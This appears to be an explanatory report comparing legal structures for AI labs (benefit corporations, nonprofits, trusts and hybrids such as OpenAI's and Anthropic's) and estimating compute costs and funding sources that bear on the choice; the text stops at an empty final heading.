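# Choosing a Legal Structure for an AI Lab: Benefit Corporation, Nonprofit or Hybrid, and the Effect on Compute and Investment

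## Legal forms open to an AI lab

An AI lab's legal form determines who owns the lab, who can dismiss its leaders, what it may do with a profit and whether anyone can sue it for abandoning its stated purpose. Most young technology firms in the United States give the choice little thought and register as ordinary corporations, very often in Delaware, whose company law investors know well.

Some AI labs have looked for a legal form that lets them raise large sums and also holds them to a mission, even when keeping to it costs money. They need the money because training and running large models takes vast amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Several founders want a binding mission because they believe their technology could do great good or great harm to people who will never own any part of the lab. These aims are hard to combine, and labs have chosen different structures.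 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and is now a company under a nonprofit's control. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a company with a public purpose in its charter and a trust that elects most of its directors. Google DeepMind is part of Google.

### Shares, boards and what directors owe

A corporation divides its ownership, called equity, into shares. A share normally carries a vote and a right to part of any profit the company pays out, and to part of the price if somebody buys the whole company. When a company sells equity, it issues new shares for cash that it never has to pay back. This suits a business that expects to spend for years before it earns much, but it gives the buyers a claim on all future profits and, usually, some say in who runs the company.

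Shareholders have an indirect say in how a corporation is run. They elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others and not for their own gain. In an ordinary corporation, they ultimately owe this duty to the shareholders. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the traditional rule as a duty to maximise stockholder value.

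In practice, courts give directors wide discretion over ordinary business decisions, and a board can usually defend spending on safety or charity as good for the firm in the long run. That discretion narrows when the company is up for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. On his account, even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

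A company can separate control from ownership, and OpenAI is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, when a restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. With one vote per share, the other shareholders could have outvoted the Foundation, but special voting rights let it appoint every director of the company. According to Not For Private Gain, the group behind an open letter against OpenAI's earlier restructuring plans, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep.

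Anthropic has also separated money from votes by selling shares that carry no ordinary vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public, describes a Class N share for "primarily strategic business partners". In November 2026 the company sold about $26 billion of these shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share once its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the equal price does not mean the vote is worthless. The sale does show that some very large investors will put in money without getting a say in elections.

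Splitting shares into classes like this is an old technique. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and that only one is for sale to the public. Lichtenberg finds precedents at the New York Times and in Silicon Valley.

### The five forms

In an ordinary for-profit corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, who answer to them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, puts Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in this group. Such a company can announce a mission. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but ABC News notes that the motto had no legal force.

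A benefit corporation is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter names a public benefit that its directors must consider. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's version of the form, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. This is a weaker obligation than putting the mission first. *Not For Private Gain* raised this objection in 2025, when OpenAI proposed to turn its operating company into a PBC, arguing that by default nobody could compel the new company to put its mission above everything else.

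Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, began as a PBC without a nonprofit parent. A company can easily leave the form, because the status rests on its charter and whoever has the votes to amend the charter can end it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023, became a benefit corporation the next month and dropped the status in May 2024. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

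A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work, pay good salaries and run a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to founders, directors or funders, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. Its directors owe their duty to the organisation and its purpose. The sitting board usually chooses new members because there are no shareholders to elect them. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, is a nonprofit lab.

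Many American nonprofits also hold charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. A charity must pursue purposes listed in the code, which include science and education, and must keep its earnings away from insiders. In exchange, it pays no federal income tax on money it earns in pursuit of its purpose, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) likens the arrangement to a contract with the state. It argues that OpenAI committed itself to a specific mission when it took the nonprofit form, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold it to that commitment. Of the forms discussed here, the nonprofit provides the strongest legal claim on an organization's mission, but enforcement depends on state officials, and Frazier doubts that they have the resources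 or political will to do it well.

A nonprofit cannot sell equity, so it must rely on gifts, grants, loans and earned income. It can get around this limit by controlling a company that sells shares to investors, while keeping the power to choose the company's board. Delaware bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the two remain separate bodies, each with its own directors and duties. OpenAI has this structure, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation stayed in control after the restructuring. The $167 billion figure is a valuation from the end of 2025. A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company has a financial reason to want that company to grow, whatever its mission may require.

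The last form replaces the nonprofit with a trust, in which trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Here the property is a special share that elects directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and its share has no claim on profits, so the trustees do not gain financially when the company does. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats: two for common shareholders to fill, one for preferred shareholders and four for the trust, which had left one of its own empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

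A company controlled by a nonprofit or through a trust still has its own legal form. OpenAI Group and Anthropic, for example, are both PBCs. In the table, "tax" means US federal income tax.

| Form | Example | Who owns it | Who picks the board | Can it sell equity? | Tax | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary for-profit corporation | Google DeepMind, as part of Google | Shareholders | Shareholders | Yes | Pays on its profits | Nobody, unless the charter or a contract provides for it |
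| Benefit corporation | Thinking Machines Lab, at its 2025 launch | Shareholders | Shareholders | Yes | Pays on its profits | In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status | Allen Institute for AI | Nobody | Usually the sitting board | No | Exempt on income from its charitable work | The state attorney general; the tax authority can withdraw the exemption |
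| Nonprofit controlling a company | OpenAI | The nonprofit, investors and staff own the company; nobody owns the nonprofit | The nonprofit | The company can | The company pays; the nonprofit is largely exempt | The attorney general, over the nonprofit; the nonprofit, through the company's board |
| Company with a trust that elects directors | Anthropic | Shareholders; the trust has no claim on profits | The trust elects a majority, shareholders the rest | Yes | Pays on its profits | The trust, through the directors it elects; shareholders too if the company is a PBC |

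The tax column matters less for a young lab than it may seem, because a company that spends more than it earns has no profit to tax. A PBC also gets no tax advantage over an ordinary corporation. A charity's exemption does not cover income from a business it regularly runs that is unrelated to its purpose, and a charity that comes to exist mainly for commercial sales can lose its tax-exempt status. A nonprofit lab that plans to fund itself mainly from a popular product needs tax advice early.

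### Benefit corporations, B Corps and charities

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps because the same nonprofit, B Lab, designed the model for the benefit corporation statutes and runs B Corp certification. A company earns this private certification by meeting B Lab's standards for its treatment of workers, customers and the environment. Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, dates the first benefit corporation statute to Maryland in 2010 and counts 36 other states that have followed.

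Only a state can make a company a benefit corporation. The company files a charter with the required provisions, and B Lab, which certifies B Corps, has no part in the process. The Delaware Code allows a public benefit corporation (PBC) to commit itself in its charter or bylaws to seek outside certification, but does not require it. A lab can therefore be a PBC without meeting any outside certifier's standard of conduct. Certification does not give anyone the right to sue.

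Charitable status is a separate matter of tax law. A gift to Anthropic would not be tax-deductible, even though the company's charter commits it to a public benefit. The terms are easy to confuse in California, where "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is the official name for an ordinary charitable nonprofit, which has no shareholders and little in common with a Delaware public benefit corporation.

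### Private firms and listed firms

"Private" is also ambiguous. It can mean that private persons rather than the government own a firm, in which case every lab in the table with an owner is private. In the financial press it usually means that the firm has not listed its shares on a stock exchange. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) uses the word in this second sense. OpenAI had by then filed a confidential S-1, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

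The "public" in "public benefit corporation" (PBC) refers to the benefit, so a PBC may be listed or unlisted. The eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems are all listed PBCs. Anthropic, a far larger PBC than any of the three, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

Listing also changes who can enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted Delaware PBC, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares to sue over it. OpenAI's own figures imply a valuation of about $500 billion in late 2025, which would make a 2% holding worth $10 billion. In a listed PBC, the threshold is the lower of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a small pension fund or a wealthy critic could afford.

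Anthropic's IPO shows how much a lab can raise by selling equity. Together with the sale of non-voting shares, it brought in about $117.6 billion before fees. That covers only a fraction of the company's compute commitments (contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years), which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is wealthy on paper, but it gave away about $41 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 organisations. A lab that lives on grants depends on giving of this kind, though few labs of any form will need as much money as Anthropic. A founder or funder choosing between the forms is weighing how much capital and compute each can obtain against any harm to the mission.

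## Estimating the cost of compute before choosing a structure

A founder should estimate the compute bill before choosing a legal form, because its size limits who could pay it. A rough estimate will do, since even one that is wrong by half is usually enough to identify the right kind of funder. At 2026 prices, a research cluster of 500 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which labs train and run most AI models) costs roughly $10 million to $20 million a year, and a one-gigawatt site costs more than $8 billion a year.

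### What renting costs

A lab that rents from a cloud company pays by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour:

rent = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so a lab that rents 500 GPUs all year pays for 4.38 million GPU-hours. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Nvidia's H100, an older but still widely used chip, at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At those prices, the lab would pay between $6.5 million and $30.6 million a year.

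Prices vary partly because providers sell different things. GMI Cloud, itself a provider, warns that the cheapest listings may leave out guaranteed availability or full network bandwidth. A lab needs full bandwidth to train one model across hundreds of GPUs, but it may not need it to run many small experiments.

Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time. GMI Cloud charges $2.00 an hour for an H100 and $4.00 for a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price of on-demand rental without a contract in November 2026 at $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024. Those chips include a consumer graphics card as well as data-centre models, so the median is only a rough guide.

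Prices also change fast enough to upset a budget. Tunguz (2026) reports that the market price of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A grant budgeted at the March price would have bought fewer than half the planned hours by late April. The contract price of the older H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

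Longer compute contracts are usually cheaper. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company attributed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme.

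A lab funded by one-year grants cannot safely sign a five-year contract, so it may pay more than a company would for the same chips. It may also struggle to find them. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps labs find GPUs, compares renting a cluster in 2026 to buying drugs.

### What owning costs

An owner pays most of the bill at the start. The purchase covers the chips, the networking that connects them, and a building with power and cooling equipment. Electricity, staff, repairs and property tax follow every year. To compare all this with rent, the lab has to spread the purchase price over the equipment's working life:

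yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + running costs

Here n is the working life in years and r is the yearly return the money could have earned elsewhere. If r is 8% and n is five years, the fraction is 0.25, so a quarter of the price counts as a cost each year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

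Epoch AI applied this method to a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a large American cloud company. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is the power available to the computers alone. The estimated cost was $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and Epoch AI attributes 60% of it to servers.

Electricity costs about $590 million a year, only 7% of the total. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that the building draws 1.14 units for every unit the computers use, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual cost is therefore one million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834.

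The result depends far more on how long the chips stay useful. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody knows how long chips bought in 2026 will stay useful, because their value depends on how good and how plentiful the next generations are.

To compare this with a rental price, a founder needs the cost per GPU-hour. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that a gigawatt costs $35 billion to build, or $5.9 million for each rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. At that price, a gigawatt holds about 5,930 racks, or 427,000 GPUs. Dividing Epoch AI's $8.5 billion by that many GPUs and by the hours in a year gives about $2.27 per GPU-hour. Bernstein and Epoch AI may define a gigawatt of capacity differently, so the figure could easily be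 off by a fifth.

### When each is cheaper

An owner pays $2.27 for every hour, including the hours when the chip sits idle, while an on-demand renter pays only for the hours used. At a rental price of $4.00, owning is cheaper if the lab keeps its chips busy more than 57% of the time (2.27 ÷ 4.00). At the March 2026 price of $2.31, the threshold was 98%, which hardly any lab could reach. If the chips last only three years, owning costs about $3.48 an hour, and the threshold against a $4.00 rental is 87%.

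These figures understate a small owner's costs, because the $2.27 is based on the scale of a very large cloud provider. A lab that buys seven racks, or 504 GPUs, for $41.3 million would spend about $0.7 million a year on electricity at Epoch AI's rates. If it also needs four engineers to keep the machines running, at $300,000 each including overheads, they would add $1.2 million a year. Renting the same GPUs at $4.00 would cost $17.7 million a year, so owning saves about $15.8 million a year and the purchase pays for itself in a little over two and a half years. If the rental price soon falls to $2.00, the saving shrinks to $6.9 million a year and the payback takes six years, by which time the lab may want different chips.

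Renting makes more sense for a lab that is new, has uneven demand, or cannot predict its income beyond a year or two. Owning can be worthwhile for a lab with steady work, several years of secure funding and people who know how to run a data centre. A lab can also own enough hardware for its everyday work and rent more for occasional large runs.

### Three clusters at 2026 prices

The table uses a rental price of $4.00 an hour, a purchase price of $5.9 million a rack, and a yearly cost of about $1.43 million a rack, which is Epoch AI's total divided equally among the racks.

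| | 500 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs | One gigawatt (about 427,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours in a year | 4.38 million | 175.2 million | 3.74 billion |
| Renting for a year | $17.5 million | $701 million | $15.0 billion |
| Racks needed | 7 | 278 | About 5,930 |
| Buying and building | $41 million | $1.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Owning, per year | $10 million | $400 million | $8.5 billion |

These figures exclude researchers' salaries, which for a 500-GPU lab may well exceed the compute bill. That lab could halve its rent to $8.8 million by using H100s at $2.00, if its work does not need the newest chips.

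Owning 20,000 GPUs would save about $300 million a year over renting if the chips stayed busy, but the lab would first need $1.6 billion and a site with about 47 megawatts of power. The real saving is probably smaller, because a customer of this size could expect to negotiate a rental price below the list price.

Estimates of the capital needed for a gigawatt vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia's estimate is $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects more expensive future generations of hardware. The rental figure for a gigawatt is only a benchmark, because labs that use 427,000 GPUs sign private multi-year contracts rather than renting at list prices. Anthropic's filings describe such contracts in unusual detail.

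### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its suppliers build and finance the data centres, and Anthropic promises to pay for the capacity over many years.

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different things at different dates. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as future leases of compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds that these deals start in 2026 and 2027 and last from one to 20 years.

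Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed them on 31 December 2025, but most of the $417 billion must have come later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the company had about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started and $54.6 billion of purchase commitments.

Mowshowitz estimates that all of Anthropic's compute commitments in the October filing total roughly $800 billion. The filing left its own total blank. Global Data Center Hub breaks the filing down into $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of unstarted leases at 30 June, plus about $245 billion of obligations added afterwards. These add up to about $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, but the categories overlap, so the sum may count some contracts twice.

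Anthropic put its own total for purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November, and raised it to $900.9 billion in another on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The $900.9 billion total is the figure to use for most purposes, but it excludes a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPU chips, planned for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to buy but left out of its table of obligations.

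Anthropic cannot easily back out of many of these contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, all of which have also invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time.

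At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The total of $146.7 billion is about twice what it owes for compute over the following year, but only 16% of its total commitment. Adding all $117.6 billion from November's share sales would bring the total to about $264 billion, or 29% of the commitment. The actual figure may be lower, because existing shareholders could sell in the same offering and Anthropic receives nothing for their shares.

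The rest has to come from customers or from new capital. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion covered the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. But the payment schedule implies well over $100 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, while revenue at the third quarter's pace would be about $68 billion a year. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described planning around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that the company could still pay if demand fell short.

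In 2025, Anthropic's compute cost 160% of its revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub. Investors covered the gap before the company could show that customers would eventually pay, because their shares gave them a claim on later profits. A donor or a government would have had to cover it without such a claim.

### Where gifts stop being enough

Fortune (2026) put the total value of America's largest philanthropic donations in 2025 at $19.2 billion, a third of it from one donor, MacKenzie Scott. The Gates Foundation planned to spend about $9 billion in 2026. The US National Science Foundation has had a budget of about $9 billion a year, and the National Institutes of Health nearly $50 billion.

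A 500-GPU cluster fits easily within these limits. It would cost $10 million to $18 million a year, between a quarter and a half of the $41 million the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025. That is a large share for one foundation, but several could split the cost, and a university or public computing programme might supply some of the hardware.

A cluster of 20,000 GPUs is near the limit of what gifts can support. It would cost $400 million to $700 million a year, or 2% to 4% of all the megagifts in the United States. One very rich donor could pay for it, and so could a government that made it a national priority. The lab would depend on that funder's continued interest, and it would need the money again every few years as its chips aged. A nonprofit could manage this, but only if the funder committed for much longer than a normal grant lasts.

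The yearly cost of owning a gigawatt of compute is close to the entire budget of the Gates Foundation or the National Science Foundation, and equals 44% of the value of America's megagifts. Anthropic's compute payments for a single year are nearly four times the value of those gifts, and even the entire budget of the National Institutes of Health would not cover them. Governments can raise sums this large for wars and major public works, but no existing research programme could give one lab that much.

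The limit is therefore between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars a year. Below it, a founder can choose a legal form based mainly on mission and control. Above it, the lab will almost certainly need investors, large revenues or government support.

### Whether the lab needs to train its own model

A lab may be able to avoid most of the cost of compute by starting from an open-weight model trained by someone else. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and alter it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

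This is enough for many missions. A lab can fine-tune an open model, training it a little further on material chosen for a particular task. It can also evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, or do interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. All of this requires access to the model's parameters or outputs, but the lab doesn't have to repeat the original training.

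The savings are large enough that a small foundation could pay to run or fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough to hold the model with some room for computation. Renting all eight for a year at $4.00 per GPU-hour costs about $280,000. Fine-tuning takes more memory and so more chips, but a two-week job on 64 GPUs costs only about $86,000 at the same rate.

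Some founders believe that safety research has to be done on the most capable models. Anthropic argued this in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), because the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large models. Raschka's three-month gap is also measured against publicly released models, and developers have stronger models internally before they release them. A researcher who works only with open models may encounter a new danger after the leading labs have built products on models that pose it.

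Outsiders also cannot rerun the training that produced a model's published parameters. A researcher who wants to know how a change early in training affects a model's honesty needs to control the training. A lab without a frontier model may also have less influence on competitors and governments, although that is much harder to test.

These are good reasons for some labs to work at the frontier, but weaker reasons to found another frontier lab. Three months is short compared with most research projects, and researchers can often develop a method on an open model and try it later on a stronger one. A lab can also study many questions about training on smaller models that it trains itself, at the cost of a 500-GPU or 20,000-GPU cluster. Researchers can also work inside a frontier lab or negotiate access to its models, though the developer then decides what they may see and publish.

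A founder should therefore list the experiments the mission requires and identify any that would not work on the best open model. If they would all work, the lab can probably fund itself with grants, and taking investors' money would bring unnecessary obligations. If the essential experiments require a new frontier model, the founder has to plan for a bill in the billions and for investors who will expect a return.

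## Funding a nonprofit lab and getting it compute

A nonprofit can raise enough money to run a lab that does not need its own frontier model, but it has to combine funding from many sources, nearly all of which attach conditions.

### Why a nonprofit has no shares to sell

Because of the nondistribution constraint, a nonprofit cannot sell investors a claim on its profits. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this constraint is also the form's main attraction. Hwang and Lund (2025) retell his theory of contract failure in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Buyers can usually compare products and complain about a bad one, but a frail patient in a nursing home can do neither, so an owner who wants more profit can cut corners unnoticed. The managers of a nonprofit home have less reason to do this because they cannot keep the savings.

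Most donors, like patients, cannot easily judge what they are paying for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot see whether it arrives. A donor to an AI safety lab may be able to judge even less, since it takes an expert to tell whether the lab chose an important problem or merely a publishable one.

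Scholars have disputed the theory for decades. Ira Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) accepts it for donors but not for customers, which barely weakens the case for a lab funded by donations. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes more broadly that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. A donor can reasonably trust the nonprofit form to keep the surplus out of private hands, but that form is poor evidence that the research will be good.

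The constraint also prevents a nonprofit from raising money by selling a share of its future profits. A donor gets no financial return however valuable the lab becomes, and the lab has to ask for more whenever the last gift runs out.

Hiring is also harder for a nonprofit because it can offer only salary, benefits and limited bonuses, while technology start-ups often make up for modest salaries with shares that could become very valuable. A job advertisement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, offers a base salary of about $160,000 to $240,000 plus a bonus. A nonprofit can pay top researchers far more. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever, its leading researcher, more than $1.9 million. But American tax law penalises insiders who take more than reasonable pay, and it charges a charity 21% of any employee's pay above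 $1 million, or $210,000 on a $2 million salary.

A mission can make up some of the difference. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) credits OpenAI's nonprofit status with helping it recruit several top researchers, including Sutskever. Hwang and Lund argue more generally that a sincere purpose motivates staff, and that giving up profit makes the purpose believable.

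### OpenAI's years on donations

OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form for much the same reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, they believed a charity could best pursue safe and beneficial AI while staying free of profit incentives. In December 2015 they announced that their backers had committed $1 billion. Emails that OpenAI later published show that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. In the emails, Elon Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure and offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

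By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13% of the announced sum. Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* quotes Altman's later description of "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. The main donors included foundations linked to Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, the game developer Gabe Newell and Amazon's cloud business.

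The nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, according to tax filings cited by WTOP. Gifts therefore roughly covered OpenAI's existing work and left nothing for growth. In 2017, it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget, and its leaders began to estimate how much compute their goal would require. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. In December 2018, Musk told them by email that even several hundred million would not be enough.

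OpenAI's leaders were probably right that donations could not pay for frontier AI research, given what compute has cost since. The 2018 shortfall is weaker evidence, because OpenAI missed a target of only $100 million, a year after losing a major donor. A nonprofit with modest ambitions and several committed funders might have been able to rely on donations.

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, and Fortune (2019) reports that its executives expected the company to attract investors who could profit. Microsoft's $1 billion investment that July was more than seven times all the donations the nonprofit says it ever received. By 2024, annual contributions to the nonprofit had fallen to $4,433. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it has committed $25 billion to funding health and technical work on "AI resilience".

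### What a billion-dollar gift would buy

If a donor hands over $1 billion and the lab spends it evenly over five years, with half going to compute, the lab has $100 million a year for chips. That is enough to keep about 2,850 B200s running all year at $4.00 an hour each. The number depends heavily on the chip and supplier.

| What the lab rents | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|
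| Older H100s at a low price | $2.00 | About 5,700 |
| B200s | $4.00 | About 2,850 |
| Recent chips at the November 2026 median | $5.45 | About 2,100 |

A donor who pays the whole sum up front helps more than one who pays in instalments. If the unspent money earns 5% a year, the lab can spend roughly $225 million a year instead of $200 million, enough to rent about 3,200 B200s. Buying the chips instead could raise that number to around 5,000, but the lab would have to spend most of its five-year compute budget at the start and hope the hardware stayed useful.

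This would be a very good research cluster, though still less than 1% of a one-gigawatt site. The other $100 million a year would pay for about 330 people at $300,000 each. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $500 million on compute and infrastructure in under five days.

### Gifts from people and foundations

Gifts on that scale are very rare in AI research. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is a better guide to what a well-known founder can raise. It is developing "Scientist AI", which would make predictions and explain its reasoning without pursuing goals of its own. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The donors included the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy (since renamed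 Coefficient Giving) and the Future of Life Institute. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over $35 million, according to LawZero.

Unrestricted gifts are the most useful because the lab can spend them on anything within its mission. Foundations often prefer restricted grants, which the lab may spend only on a named project. These grants commonly run for one to three years, and many foundations cap the share that can go on rent, accounting and other overheads. A lab with millions in the bank can therefore be unable to replace a failed server if no grant covers it.

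Relying on one donor also creates a tax problem. An American charity normally must get at least a third of its support over five years from the public or government. Money from any one private donor counts as public only up to 2% of the total. If a lab raises $50 million over that period, one donor's gifts count for at most $1 million. Grants from governments and most other public charities count in full. A lab that fails both this test and a looser one set at 10% becomes a private foundation, which pays a small tax on its investment income and faces strict limits on dealings with its main donors.

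A nonprofit may even have to return a donation. Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was among OpenAI's donors. After his companies collapsed in 2022, the bankruptcy estate tried to recover money they had given to charities. One of those charities, Effective Ventures, agreed to return about $27 million.

The OpenAI Foundation poses a newer version of the donor problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports unease among nonprofit leaders about whether the foundation is independent of the company, and notes that critics of the restructuring received subpoenas in the related litigation. A lab that evaluates OpenAI's models could use the foundation's money, but it would have to explain why others should trust findings funded by OpenAI stock.

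### Grants from governments

Governments can give more than most foundations. In February 2026, Quebec announced $36 million for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded (Mila, 2026). That month, Hemmadi (2026) reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff and that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to back it. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, several times what it had raised from donors.

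The "up to" in that announcement sets a ceiling, so the lab may receive less. The money also has national purposes. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that it will go towards a Berlin office and a partnership for "sovereign" compute in Canada, which is capacity under the country's control. The staffing plan would use much of the money. If 200 people cost US$200,000 each, payroll would be US$40 million a year, and the full grant would cover a little over five years of it, with nothing left for chips.

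In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) makes about 11,000 new awards a year from more than 40,000 proposals. Most are far too small to fund a large cluster. Its mid-scale infrastructure programme funds projects between the size of ordinary research grants and national facilities, with upper-level awards of roughly $20 million to $100 million. Applicants compete for these awards, and recipients have to account for the spending and build what they proposed. A lab can also lose an award after receiving it. In 2025, the NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants after a change of administration.

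### Donated chips and public supercomputers

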